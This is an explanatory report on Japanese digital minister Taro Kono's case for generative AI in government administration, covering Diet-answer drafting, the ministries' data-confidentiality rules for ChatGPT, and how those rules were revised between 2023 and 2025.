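# Taro Kono on using ChatGPT and generative AI in Japanese government administration

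## Who was Taro Kono, and why did Japan's ministries consider ChatGPT in 2023?

Taro Kono (born 1963) is a Japanese politician from the Liberal Democratic Party who served as digital minister from 10 August 2022 to 1 October 2024. During his term, Japan's ministries first had to decide whether their staff could use generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Kono came to argue that generative AI would relieve officials of routine work, and that its benefits would far outweigh its drawbacks if the government handled data carefully. Several other ministers also had views on the subject, and some had raised it before he did.

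### Kono's offices

Since 1996, Kono has been a member of the House of Representatives, the lower house of Japan's parliament, the Diet. Before becoming digital minister, he was foreign minister and defence minister. He was also minister for administrative reform twice, from October 2015 to August 2016 and from September 2020 to October 2021, and ran the COVID-19 vaccine roll-out during his second term.

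As digital minister in August 2022, Kono was also responsible for consumer affairs, food safety and civil service reform, according to his official profile, *KONO Taro* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan). He did not get administrative reform back at first. The Cabinet Secretariat (2023), which coordinates the ministries for the prime minister, listed Naoki Okada as responsible for administrative reform on 1 September 2023, and Kono as responsible for the national civil service system and the organisation of the administration.

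So the working conditions of central government officials fell within Kono's brief, and this was his third time in charge of civil service reform. His responsibility was limited, since the prime minister formally adopts the yearly personnel policy and each ministry manages its own staff. But his colleagues could fairly expect him to work on the problem of officials' late nights, regardless of his views on chatbots.

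Kono gained more responsibilities after a cabinet reshuffle in September 2023. By 1 April 2024, the Cabinet Secretariat (2024) listed him as responsible for administrative reform again, and for cybersecurity, which had been under another minister, Koichi Tani, in the September 2023 list.

### What the Digital Agency could require of other ministries

The government founded the Digital Agency on 1 September 2021 to lead the digitisation of administration. It opened with about 600 staff, roughly 130 of them from private companies. The *Act on the Establishment of the Digital Agency* (Japanese Law Translation, 2021) makes the prime minister its formal head. The digital minister assists the prime minister, oversees the agency's affairs and supervises its staff, so in practice he leads it.

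The agency's strongest means of influence is the budget for the central government's information systems. It requests this budget in one lump sum, then either spends the money itself or allocates it to the ministries with principles they are to follow. It also oversees the ministries' system projects and develops the systems they share. This arrangement does not cover national security systems.

The agency has much less control over how another ministry's staff do their work. The digital minister can send the head of that ministry a recommendation but cannot issue an order. The head "must fully respect" the recommendation, and the digital minister can then require a report on what the ministry did about it. If the matter is pressing enough, the digital minister can ask the prime minister to use the prime minister's own power to direct the ministries.

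Kono could therefore decide how quickly his own agency adopted ChatGPT, and he could offer other ministries a tool or press them to use one. But he could not order the agriculture ministry to adopt ChatGPT or the foreign ministry to stop using it. The Act also excludes the promotion of important cybersecurity policies from the agency's coordinating role, which matters because ChatGPT sends whatever an official types to an outside company. A government-wide rule required the ministries to agree, and the Act provides the Digital Society Promotion Council as a place to do so. The prime minister chairs the council, the digital minister and the chief cabinet secretary are vice-chairs, and all the other ministers are members.

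### How officials prepare Diet answers

Much of the early argument about ChatGPT in government concerned one kind of paperwork. Lawmakers submit their questions to ministers in advance, and most ministers reply by reading from what Time called "reams of prepared text". Officials draft these replies, known here as Diet answers. The Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs, the government's central personnel office, described the process in a survey of all the ministries, the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs' *国会対応業務に関する実態調査 結果* (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

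1. A lawmaker gives notice of a question.
2. Officials meet the lawmaker, occasionally online, to find out what exactly the question is.
3. They report it back and register it, and the ministries and divisions concerned settle who has to answer.
4. The division that ends up with the question drafts an answer.
5. The draft goes up through senior officials to the minister's secretaries, who correct it on the way. Other ministries may have to agree to the wording.
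6. Staff assemble and print the final set, traditionally with index tabs stuck on by hand.
7. Officials brief the minister on the answers, sometimes early on the morning of the sitting.

The bureau timed this work from 14 November to 10 December 2022. On average, officials could not start on the last answer for a committee sitting until 19:54, and they finished the whole set at 2:56 the next morning. These averages leave out cases where a weekend or holiday came in between.

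This is partly because the questions arrive late. Lawmakers gave 864 notices in the period, and 372 of them (43%) came after noon on the day before the sitting, including 56 after 18:00. The meeting with the lawmaker and the negotiation over who answers come after that. A committee's set of answers is complete only when the last one is, so a single late question can keep many people at their desks. The problem was also getting worse. The average time at which officials could begin the last answer was 18:46 in a survey of the 2020 autumn session and 19:55 in this period, measured the same way.

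A chatbot that writes drafts would help mainly with the fourth step. The bureau did not divide the seven hours between writing and clearance, so its figures don't show how much time a quicker first draft would save. A chatbot for officials also would not make lawmakers send their questions earlier.

Some ministries were already working on the other steps with ordinary office software. The economy ministry set deadlines of an hour and a half for clearance by the ministry's secretariat, three hours for the minister's secretaries and four for delivery, all counted from when staff circulated the list of questions. One team at the education ministry retyped question summaries from PDFs into the messaging service Slack so that colleagues could divide them up. The Digital Agency had moved nearly the whole process into Microsoft Teams, and its ministers could answer in the Diet from a tablet. One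 of its officials told the bureau that staff welcomed the tablets because they had removed much of the late-night printing and tabbing. ChatGPT came out in the third week of the survey.

In fiscal 2024, which began in April 2024, 5,121 central government employees worked more than 100 hours of overtime in a month, and 7,118 averaged more than 80 hours a month over a period of two to six months, according to National Personnel Authority figures reported in *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses* (Jiji Press, 2026). Japan treats both levels as warning signs for death from overwork. Jiji named preparing answers for the Diet as a major cause of the overtime, along with work on budgets and legislation. The figures come from more than a year after the first debate about ChatGPT, so they are evidence that the problem lasted but do not measure its extent in 2023.

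The government was worried about recruitment too. In its personnel policy for fiscal 2023, *令和５年度における人事管理運営方針* (2023), the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs reported that officials who wanted to leave early mostly blamed long hours and a lack of fulfilment, and that many staff complained of inefficient or unnecessary tasks. It proposed reviewing routine work and making the fullest possible use of digital technology. In a summary of the policy, the Cabinet Secretariat singled out Diet-related work for further improvement. The Digital Agency's *各府省庁DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2025), a set of requests to the ministries, reported that between fiscal 2015 and 2024 applications fell 32% for the general civil service examination (from 35,640 to 24,240) and 25% for the examination that feeds the senior career track.

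The prime minister adopted that personnel policy on 28 March 2023. ChatGPT, which could write passable official prose in seconds, understandably caught ministers' attention that spring.

### ChatGPT reaches the Diet and the cabinet

ChatGPT was first used in the Diet the next day. Kazuma Nakatani of the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party had asked the chatbot what it would ask the prime minister if it were a member of the lower house, and he used the replies to write his questions about a COVID-19 bill. One question, the Taipei Times reported, was whether Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had listened enough to local governments and health workers. Nakatani also had ChatGPT write an answer, which he read out for comparison with Kishida's. He called the chatbot's version "more sincere and focused", according to The Japan News' *ChatGPT raises host of issues over extent of usage* (2023).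 The stunt was pointed because officials had helped to prepare Kishida's answer, so Nakatani was comparing the chatbot's draft with civil servants' work.

Also on 29 March, the University of Tokyo AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo (2023) submitted a paper to a government economic council, explaining that ChatGPT had passed 100 million users in two months and could converse, translate, summarise and write programs. By 30 March, a project team from Kono's own party, the Liberal Democratic Party, had drafted a white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), calling for a new national AI strategy. One expert had told the team that nearly all existing white-collar work would probably be affected.

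Then Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy, and reporters in Tokyo began asking ministers what Japan would do. Kono took the question at a press conference on 7 April. He discussed the ban in terms of European data protection law and mentioned plans to take up AI at the G7 digital ministers' meeting that Japan was to host at the end of the month (Digital Agency, *河野大臣記者会見(令和5年4月7日)*, 2023). These early remarks concerned regulation abroad and had nothing to do with Diet answers.

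On Monday 10 April, Chief Cabinet Secretary Hirokazu Matsuno, the government's main spokesman, told reporters that Japan would consider adopting technology like ChatGPT in government if the privacy and cybersecurity concerns could be resolved, according to the news report *Japan Considers Government Adoption of ChatGPT-Like AI Technology, Wants Privacy Concerns Resolved* (2023). He committed the government to very little, but made clear that it would not follow Italy straight away. Shortly afterwards, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Kishida and spoke of opening an office in Japan.

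Economy minister Yasutoshi Nishimura went further at a briefing on 11 April and called for active use of ChatGPT, including for Diet answers. Kono made his case for generative AI in government offices ten weeks later, in an interview that Arab News Japan published on 22 June as *Generative AI use by govt staff has “big benefit* (2023). Before either minister endorsed the idea, Nakatani had shown the Diet what a chatbot's answer might sound like.

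Nishimura soon became more careful. The Japan News reported that by 21 April he was calling AI a powerful supplement to officials' work but insisting that "it is the job of humans to come up with the final answers". In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), from the same day, he acknowledged worries about privacy, copyright and leaks of confidential information, and said he preferred flexible rules to uniform controls imposed in advance.

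The backlash in between was about more than leaks. Shinji Hirai, the governor of Tottori prefecture, said on 20 April that he had blocked ChatGPT on the prefecture's office computers. He argued that if AI-generated text became the answers given to the assembly, government would have "abandoned democracy". Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a professor at Keio University, warned that AI could in effect take over legislative power. This objection would stand even if the software were perfectly secure and accurate, since it concerns who is answering to the elected members. Its strength depends on how far ministers answer for themselves now. A minister who reads out an official's text is already not fully doing so, and Nishimura's revised position, that a machine may help as long as a human decides, would change that little.

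The city of Yokosuka began a trial of ChatGPT on 20 April, with a ban on entering confidential or personal information. In central government, the agriculture ministry was first, according to The Decoder (2023). It planned to use ChatGPT, with only public information, to help update and simplify the online manuals for subsidy applicants. A ministry official told The Japan News that these manuals needed thousands of revisions a year, including minor ones. This was the kind of tedious work criticized in the personnel policy, and it didn't raise the constitutional problems that Diet answers did.

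By now ministries were taking different approaches, and the government wanted a common one. It formed the AI Strategy Team, which first met on 24 April, for 25 minutes. The minutes, the Cabinet Office's *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), list Hideki Murai, an adviser to the prime minister, as chair. Officials attended from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency and the ministries for communications, education and the economy, along with staff from the national cybersecurity centre and the Personal Information Protection Commission. No cabinet minister belonged to the team. Kono's agency sent two officials, and the agriculture ministry, the one with a project under way, is not on the attendance list.

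The team compared what ministries were doing or planning, heard about preparations for the G7 meeting and discussed precautions for using ChatGPT. Its members agreed to keep confidential information out of chatbots, according to Arab News Japan's *Japan govt starts discussing use of generative AI* (2023). They left the formal decision to the executive committee of the Digital Society Promotion Council. On 8 May 2023, the ministries reached their first agreement on staff use of ChatGPT and similar tools.

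## What did Kono want generative AI to do for officials?

Kono gave his fullest account of the subject in an interview with the news agency Jiji Press, which Arab News Japan published on 22 June 2023. By then, Nishimura had already proposed using ChatGPT for Diet answers. Sim (2023), in *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*, counted at least six cabinet ministers who had backed it by mid-May as a way to raise productivity. They were Kono, Nishimura and the ministers for agriculture, health, science and communications. In his interview, Kono also discussed what officials should do with the time they saved.

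His emphasis had also changed since the spring. In Kono's *April 30th Press Conference*, a statement on his website about the G7 digital ministers' meeting, he warned that generative AI drawing on misinformation could cause chaos in society and that mishandled data could breach privacy. Less than eight weeks later, he was mostly talking about office work, and he expected "a big benefit". He already knew the subject well, having campaigned for years against the personal seals, floppy disks and fax machines that Japan's bureaucracy still used.

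### Summaries, slides and routine work

Kono's first example was a government white paper, a long public report on a field of policy. An official could put the full text into an AI tool and easily get a summary or PowerPoint slides.

Summarizing white papers is a modest use and probably the safest one Kono mentioned. A published white paper contains no secrets, so uploading it would raise few of the data concerns he attached to his support. An official can also check a doubtful sentence in the summary against the original. Omissions are harder to catch, because only someone who knows the white paper will notice that an awkward finding is missing, and summaries are most useful to people who haven't read the original.

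Kono told Jiji that officials needed more time for creative work and that AI might be able to take over more and more of the tasks that are necessary but not very creative. He did not list these tasks or estimate how much of an official's week they fill. Work on the agriculture ministry's subsidy manuals would be an obvious candidate.

But generative AI would help only with "routine" work that consists of producing or reworking text. Much of the drudgery around Diet answers, such as registering questions and printing the final set, involves no writing. Kono did not indicate how much of officials' routine work is writing.

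### First drafts of ministers' statements

Kono's most ambitious example was the statements that ministers read out in the Diet. His argument, most of which Jiji paraphrased, runs roughly like this:

1. Generative AI may be able to write first drafts of these statements, though the drafts would probably be very moderate and boring.
2. The most important thing is to decide how deep a statement should go, that is, whether the minister should say more than the draft does, and how much more.
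3. If AI writes the drafts, officials will have more time to think about this. (Kono left this step more or less unspoken.)
4. If officials spend more time on it, debate in the Diet should become livelier.

The argument is attractive because the software's dull drafts don't matter much if everyone treats them as a starting point. The second step is a judgement about what officials are for, so evidence can't settle it. The other steps are claims about how software, officials and ministers behave, and Kono offered no evidence for them in the interview.

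The first step had already had one small test in March 2023, when the opposition lawmaker Kazuma Nakatani compared ChatGPT's answer with Prime Minister Kishida's. As Sim reported it, ChatGPT's answer was that the government was working to reflect the opinions of local governments and health workers, which is a moderate answer. Kishida made nearly the same point, but he added that the bill was being amended and named the associations of governors, mayors, doctors, nurses and hospitals whose requests the government was answering. He defended his answer as "more specific in naming the people involved".

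Kono was right, at least in this case, that the chatbot's version would be bland. But the officials' version was not daring either, and what it added was mainly facts. This makes it hard to separate routine drafting from creative decisions about depth, because drafting includes finding out which associations asked for what. That research may also be how officials learn what the minister could safely add.

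The third step needs figures on drafting time, which the government's survey of Diet work did not include. Even if AI saved an hour, an official working in the middle of the night might reasonably use it to go home. Kono wanted AI both to make office work easier and to give officials more time to think, but the same hour can't do both. Worse, a tired official might simply send a bland but acceptable draft to a superior.

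In the fourth step, Kono assumes that ministers' answers are dull because officials lack the time to consider anything bolder. Officials may also be cautious because a minister's words in the Diet commit the government, and because other ministries sometimes have to agree to the wording. More time would not change that. Kono had run several ministries and was well placed to know, but he gave no example of an answer that would have been bolder if his staff had had a few more hours.

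Kono's version partly addresses Governor Hirai's complaint about democracy, because people would still decide what the minister says. However, Kono expected government staff to do much of the thinking.

The Digital Agency later had a similar aim. In October 2026, it released a prototype tool for drafting Diet answers, meant to give staff more time to work on their substance, according to AiSeek's *デジタル庁、約18万人向けに国会答弁作成支援AIの試作版を提供* (2026).

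### Kono's own experience with ChatGPT

Kono described two of his own uses of ChatGPT in 2023, and they turned out very differently.

Kono told Jiji that he had used generative AI to write a congratulatory speech for a former member of the upper house who was receiving an honour. He thought the speech was very good. It mentioned the former lawmaker's admirable personality and the main focus of their activities.

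In an interview that Bloomberg broadcast in May, Kono said he had also asked ChatGPT who he was, and it had wrongly identified him as the prime minister of Japan, according to the South China Morning Post's *He’s the guy pushing Japan to embrace AI*. He concluded that "you need to be careful".

ChatGPT at the time had little information about events after 2021, but that does not explain the mistake, because Kono had never been prime minister. He ran for the leadership of his party in 2021 and lost to Kishida in a run-off. The mistake may have come from text that year mentioning his name close to the title, but this is only a guess. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT misidentified Japan’s PM, digital minister says* noted that OpenAI warned users on its website that the chatbot might occasionally produce incorrect information.

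Two anecdotes can't establish how often ChatGPT was right, and the reports don't give Kono's exact prompts or the version he used. But the anecdotes illustrate why a good speech is weak evidence for a good Diet answer. A congratulatory speech has to be warm and well phrased, and praise for an admirable personality would suit almost anyone being honoured. The account of the person's career had to be accurate, but Kono presumably knew enough about a fellow politician to spot a serious error. A question about who holds an office has only one correct answer, however well the reply is worded.

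A Diet answer needs both the right tone and correct facts. The mistake about the prime minister was unusually easy to catch because the question was about the person asking it. An official working at midnight is more likely to encounter a wrong date, or a plausible but false sentence about what a previous minister told a committee, and the draft's style would not reveal the error. This remained a concern in October 2026, when the Digital Agency warned users of its drafting tool that generative AI can present false or unsupported information convincingly.

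Kono gave Bloomberg a partial explanation for errors in Japanese. There is less data in a minority language than in English, he said, "so it could be skewed". He said the government was discussing the creation of data sets with Microsoft and other providers. In the Jiji interview he said that it would be better to have Japanese-made AI, and that developing it at home would enlarge the market and improve the technology. Better Japanese data might well reduce mistakes about Japanese politicians, but answers would still need checking.

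### A shrinking population as a reason to use AI

In the same Bloomberg interview, Kono addressed the fear that AI would put people out of work. "Robots are not a threat to the labour force in Japan," he said, because the population is shrinking, and Japan was therefore more eager to try new AI technologies. Kishida made a similar case that month, when he told the government's new AI Strategy Council that AI could raise productivity amid labour shortages.

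The point has some force for the ministries, which had trouble attracting applicants and whose staff worked very long hours. Unemployment among officials was hardly the pressing danger. But a labor shortage across the whole economy does not protect every worker. The tasks Kono described to Jiji were office tasks, and a clerk whose tasks disappear can't necessarily take a vacant job in nursing or bus driving.

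He returned to the subject on 11 October 2023, at the first meeting of a council on digital administrative and fiscal reform. Kishida chaired the council and Kono, as the responsible minister, ran the discussion. According to the minutes from デジタル行財政改革会議 (2023), Kono opened with Japan's rapidly falling population, ageing society, emptying rural areas and shortage of workers, and said necessary public services would become hard to provide. His main proposal for AI was for municipalities, which were each answering residents' enquiries by telephone. He wanted AI, chatbots or a shared call centre to take over some of that work. He did not mention ministry staff using generative AI.

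Other members of the council said more about what AI could replace. Katsuya Uenoyama, who heads the AI company PKSHA Technology, thought that AI and digital tools could do more than half of what was needed to maintain and improve public services with fewer people. Makiko Nakamuro, an economist at Keio University, was more cautious about education. She said studies abroad showed that almost all attempts to replace teachers with technology had gone badly, so technology should complement teachers. Her evidence fits Kono's claim that AI helps workers, but it also suggests a limit to that claim, because a tool that works only alongside a skilled person cannot fill a post that nobody applies for.

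The government kept using the labour argument after Kono left office. In May 2025 the Digital Agency told ministries that it was becoming impossible to keep assigning so many staff to running information systems. In April 2026 Digital Minister Hisashi Matsumoto presented AI help with drafting Diet answers as a way to tackle staff shortages, as Jiji reported in *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*. A month later the Digital Agency gave population decline as the reason officials should use AI in their daily work.

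### Would checking use up the time saved?

A staff shortage is a good reason to want help, but a chatbot may not provide it. In April 2023, an economist observed that officials would have to scrutinise every answer the AI produced, and a senior official at the economy ministry thought the technology did not suit government work, even though the ministry's own minister was promoting its use.

The economist's objection is that AI saves time on a document only if prompting the tool, checking the result and correcting it take less time than writing the document without it. They probably do for a speech of congratulation. But for a Diet answer full of figures and precedents, an official may have to look up everything they would have looked up without AI, and also check for errors they would not have made themselves.

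Ministries already check every Diet answer, but senior reviewers can normally assume that the author knows the subject and has looked at the file. If a chatbot writes the first draft, someone in the responsible division who knows the subject has to check it against the file before the usual review begins.

Kono did not really answer this objection. In his remark to Bloomberg about being careful, he accepted that officials must check AI's answers but did not say how long that would take. When Jiji asked him about the drawbacks of AI a few weeks later, he talked about data safety and the protection of personal information. He did not mention wrong answers, although he had recently received one himself. His claim that the merits would far outweigh the demerits for central government staff therefore does not account for the time spent checking, which was the main drawback in the economist's argument.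 Measurements of the time officials saved came only later.

Uenoyama gave the reform council a different answer in October. He said that AI, like people, will never be completely accurate, and that Japan should give up its perfectionism and settle in advance who is responsible when something goes wrong. He was thinking mainly of self-driving vehicles, whose accident rates can be compared with those of human drivers. The idea only partly applies to Diet answers. Officials make mistakes too, so perfection is the wrong standard, but the minister who reads out a false statement is responsible for it whether a person or AI wrote the draft.

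Kono's remarks go a little further towards answering the official at the economy ministry. He picked out some government tasks that seem to suit the technology quite well, such as summarising a public document. In the Diet, he limited AI to first drafts, though these remain the hardest case. Whether that would have satisfied the official depends on what exactly the official thought unsuitable.

According to Asia Business Daily's *Writing National Assembly Response with ChatGPT*, the Mainichi newspaper reported in late July 2023, five weeks after the Jiji interview appeared, that the Digital Agency was spending 300 million yen to use Microsoft's ChatGPT-based technology for a year. The agency reportedly planned to use it to draft Diet answers and meeting minutes.

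### Kono's later statements

Kono's known statements on officials' use of generative AI come almost entirely from 2023. None is from 2024, although he remained digital minister until October of that year. He spoke to the press often and may well have said something that is now hard to find, so this gap does not show that he had lost interest or changed his mind. The topics at his press conference on 8 March included regulatory reform, ride-sharing and telework guidelines, according to a summary of the Digital Agency's *河野大臣記者会見(令和6年3月8日)* (2024). On 4 June he presented the results of experiments in Kanagawa prefecture on digital tools for disaster response, according to a summary of the agency's *河野大臣記者会見(令和6年6月4日)* (2024).

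Two years after leaving the post, Kono was still promoting ChatGPT, this time to politicians. On 12 November 2026 he announced on X that he had sent prompts for language training with the chatbot to the offices of all Liberal Democratic Party members of the Diet, according to J-CAST ニュース's *「語学研修用のチャッピー」自民党がChatGPT活用 河野太郎氏が議員に呼びかけ* (2026).

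## What limits did Kono set on data, and how did they fit the government's rules?

In the June 2023 interview on Arab News Japan, Kono said the merits of generative AI would "far outweigh demerits at least for central government staff", provided that they handled data carefully. That included keeping data safe and protecting personal and sensitive information, but he gave no further detail. The ministries had already set their own rules for handling data six weeks earlier, in the staff-use agreement of 8 May.

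It isn't clear which data Kono meant. Earlier in the same interview, he said the benefit depended on careful handling of "learning data", which normally means training data, the material developers use to build a model. The text an official types into a chatbot is input data, which raises different problems. If an official pastes a draft trade deal into ChatGPT, OpenAI has it immediately, even if the company never trains a model on it. If the company does train on it, fragments may also later appear in answers to other users. Whether developers may train on text and personal data from the web is a separate question for regulators and developers to settle, and an official's care doesn't affect it.

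### Italy's ban and the data that models learn from

Kono addressed web data first, in response to Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. The Italian privacy regulator, which suspected OpenAI of illegally collecting vast amounts of personal data, had ordered the ban on 30 March 2023, The Japan Times reported. At his press conference on 7 April, Kono linked the ban to European data protection law and said he hoped "the G7 would send out a unified message". Japan was about to host the G7, but he left open what the message should be.

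Italy lifted the ban on 28 April, the day before the G7 digital ministers met in Takasaki. OpenAI had by then made the changes the regulator required to lift it, but the investigation continued, according to *ChatGPT等に対する各国の個人情報保護当局の対応*, a government summary of foreign regulators' responses.

In June, Kono told Jiji that Europe wanted to restrict the use of training data out of concern for human rights and privacy. He said Japan, the United States and Britain gave priority to developing AI and would restrict the data only when necessary. This was roughly right at the time. Italy had stopped ChatGPT, while Britain's regulator had published points for developers to watch. But Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission was also concerned about privacy. On 2 June it issued a public warning about generative AI services and sent OpenAI a separate one, as it announced in *生成AIサービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について*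 (2023). The disagreement was more about how much a regulator should do before a company had fixed the problem than about whether privacy mattered.

Kono had explained his general attitude to risk on 26 May, at a meeting of the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts. According to the Cabinet Office's *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), he said that Japan should deal properly with risks such as disinformation, but that it would close off what AI could do if it looked only at the risks and became needlessly timid. He wanted the government to assess the risks and the possibilities with equal accuracy. This general position doesn't settle which training data should be off limits.

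One council member worried that Japanese developers would be cautious about training on the work of the country's creators, out of consideration for them, while foreign companies trained on it anyway. Another pointed out that most data sets were in English, and that a model's quality depends on both the language and culture of its data.

This second point resembles Kono's own worry about small Japanese data sets and helps explain why he preferred light restrictions. Losing data matters more for a language that has comparatively little of it, especially if the government wants Japanese-made AI, as Kono did. He told Jiji there was still a debate over whether Japan should develop its own platforms alone or with other countries.

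But a Japanese model alone would not solve the problem of confidential information, because under the ministries' rules, a Japanese chatbot that anyone could use by accepting standard terms would fall into the same category as ChatGPT. The location of the servers still matters. In February 2025, after Kono had left office, the secretariat of the Digital Society Promotion Council's executive committee warned ministries about DeepSeek, a Chinese service that stores users' data in China, where Chinese law applies.

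### Confidentiality levels and the public ChatGPT

The staff-use agreement relies on a classification of government information from the common security standards. The communications ministry summarised it in a paper for a working group on AI in municipalities, *自治体におけるAIの利用に関するワーキンググループ（第４回）事務局提出資料* (2025):

- Level 3 covers secret and top secret documents.
- Level 2 covers other information that is probably exempt from disclosure under the freedom of information law. Information that identifies a person normally belongs here.
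- Level 1 covers everything else.

The rules class levels 2 and 3 as information requiring confidentiality. Officials may not use terms-of-service cloud services, such as the public ChatGPT, for this information because these services rarely meet the government's security requirements. A ministry that accepts the same standard terms as everybody else usually can't ask the provider for special security or data handling. This reasoning was still the same in the last version of the agreement, the Digital Agency's *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ（第2.1版）* (2025).

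The same reasoning would apply to a free file-sharing site, and the ministries took it from their existing standards. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the AI Strategy Team's first meeting, on 24 April, officials confirmed an approach based on the existing security rules. The later versions of the agreement are stricter than the standards in one respect, at least in wording, because they rule out confidential information on such services without the standards' qualification "in principle".

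Officials could use the public ChatGPT for level 1 information, but only with permission. The ministry first had to decide which kinds of work were suitable. An official then checked the service's terms and applied, stating the purpose and who would use it. A designated approver decided whether the risk was acceptable, recorded the service and appointed someone to manage its use. The agreement also warned against "shadow IT", meaning online services that staff use without their organisation's approval, because nobody can track who is using what.

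### Contracted services and the three versions

A ministry can instead sign its own contract with a provider and negotiate how the provider protects its data. The agreement treated services under such contracts separately, and most changes between its versions concerned them.

| | 8 May 2023 | 15 September 2023 | 25 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ChatGPT and similar services | No information requiring confidentiality; approval within the ministry; report to the AI Strategy Team before use | Same ban and approval, but no report | Unchanged |
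| Contracted services, level 1 information | Report to the Team and obtain its consent | Approval within the ministry; no report | Unchanged |
| Contracted services, level 2 information | Report to the Team and obtain its consent | Some information allowed after a risk analysis, if the ministry meets set conditions and the Team consents | Same conditions, but a new interministerial committee gives consent |

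The September revision was the important one. Its conditions appear in the Cabinet Office draft sent to the AI Strategy Council a week earlier, *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ（第２版）（案）* (2023). A ministry had to tell users that the service contained generative AI and make clear who was responsible when someone used its output. It had to limit the users at first, for instance to national or municipal officials. It also had to log prompts and answers, collect feedback, and assess the risks from training data, likely prompts and the output's effect on society. Members of the public could use the service only if they knew it was a test and agreed to take part. The ministry then sent the Team a plan describing all this.

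Masanao Ozaki, the Digital Agency's parliamentary secretary (a junior minister under Kono), gave the reasons in a written statement to the council on 8 September, recorded in the Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). He wrote that ministries had been using level 1 information, the least sensitive kind, without trouble, and that more AI providers were likely to gain certification under ISMAP, the government's security assessment programme for cloud services. Four months' experience with level 1 information is only modest evidence about anything more sensitive. The second reason was a forecast, but it addressed the obstacle, since a certified provider can offer what isn't available under standard terms.

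Koichi Tani, then the minister for cybersecurity, told the same meeting that preventing leaks of confidential information was important and that he would keep watching how the agreement worked. One expert member was more impatient and said it felt very odd that an AI council was still receiving papers made without AI.

The executive committee adopted the revision in writing on 15 September, according to a summary of the Digital Agency's *第10回デジタル社会推進会議幹事会・書面開催* (2023). The March 2025 version mainly changed who received the reports, because the government had set up new interministerial AI bodies in December 2024. A broader guideline on buying and using generative AI was adopted on 27 May 2025 and took effect that month, according to the secretariat of the government's AI advisory board. The guideline's current version, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), confirms that the agreement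 is no longer in force. Officials still can't, in principle, put information requiring confidentiality into terms-of-service tools.

### Reporting to the AI Strategy Team

In June 2023, ministries received a set of questions and answers on the agreement, *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せに関するQ&A*. A ministry had to report a public AI service before staff began using it for work, and a contracted one while still considering it. The report listed the service and its provider, the purpose, the confidentiality of the information, the period, the users and the approver. Ministries could submit the paperwork from their own internal approval, so reporting probably took little extra writing.

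Reports were due by noon each Friday. The Team's office, run by officials from the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency, collected them and passed them to the Team the following week. The Team gave its consent where necessary and could ask the ministry to come and explain.

It was harder to decide what counted as using generative AI. Noise cancellation in a video call might technically qualify, but ministries didn't have to report it because it carried none of generative AI's particular risks. They probably did have to report using the chat function in Microsoft's search engine Bing, or using AI to write a document they would publish under their own name, since they might have to explain publicly how they had made sure the document was reliable. A contractor's experiments with AI outside its government work were exempt.

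The system let the government see what ministries were doing, but an official with a harmless idea might wait well over a week to try it. In September the ministries dropped the reporting requirement for uses that involved no confidential information.

### A white paper and a Diet answer

Kono gave the example of summarising a published white paper. The text is public, so it is level 1, and an official can paste it into the public ChatGPT if the ministry allows that kind of task and the approver agrees. Until September 2023, the ministry also had to report the use to the AI Strategy Team. The October 2023 edition of the questions and answers warned that entering even level 1 information in large amounts could cause leaks, but this is of little concern for a document that anyone can download.

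The October edition treated drafting white papers as level 2 work, even though the ministry intends to publish the result. The communications ministry's guidelines for municipalities instead put draft white papers in the lowest level.

An official might instead have to draft a Diet answer from unpublished notes on a policy that ministries are still negotiating. The notes are probably level 2, so the official could not use the public ChatGPT, however carefully. To use a contracted service, the ministry would have needed the Team's consent from the beginning, and from September 2023 it also had to analyse the risks and meet the listed conditions. The October edition made this route clearer by giving examples of suitable level 2 work, including drafting anticipated questions and answers for later publication, which is close to drafting a Diet answer.

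However, Kono's limits did not fit the government's rules perfectly. A minister reads the answer aloud in public, but the official would paste in the notes behind it, which may never become public. The ministry's risk analysis would have to cover those notes too. If they included a secret document, they would be level 3, and the agreement offered no way to use them.

Personal information in the notes would be a further problem, and deleting the names might not solve it. One participant in the municipal working group argued that a document with the names blacked out is still personal information if the office keeps the original and can easily match the two.

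An official who uses an AI draft is responsible for it. In the October edition's example, an official researches a topic with AI and writes a report from the results, which a colleague then relies on. The official who wrote the report is responsible for its contents. The ministries were advised to check AI output thoroughly before using it and to treat it as an aid in preparing an answer.

### Kono's condition and the agreement compared

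Kono and the ministries agreed on the main point, that officials should use generative AI within limits on data and that Japan did not need a ban. Both also considered personal information important. But "carefully" sounds like advice to the individual official, and the agreement left officials much less discretion. They couldn't decide alone that a task was harmless, even if it was, and they couldn't enter level 2 information into the public ChatGPT, however careful they were.

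In June 2023, an official who took up Kono's idea of AI drafts for ministers would have broken the rules by entering unpublished notes into the public ChatGPT. Kono did not specify a tool, so he wasn't recommending this, but his idea depended on contracted services much more than his summary of a white paper did. Municipal officials later ran into the same difficulty. One told the communications ministry's working group that generative AI was no use for work without level 2 information, although people were still reluctant to enter personal data. The September 2023 revision was therefore important to Kono's plans.

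The agreement was also broader than his condition, since it covered responsibility for the output as well as the safety of the input. It was vague about training by providers. Ministries had to assess the risks of "data used for training", but the agreement did not expressly require them to stop a provider from training on what officials typed. Draft guidance in March 2025, five months after Kono left office, was clearer. Before entering personal information held by a ministry, officials were to make sure that the provider would not use it for machine learning, because any use beyond producing the answer might break the privacy law. The agreement did not address what developers could train on in general, which was the subject of Kono's contrast between Europe and Japan.

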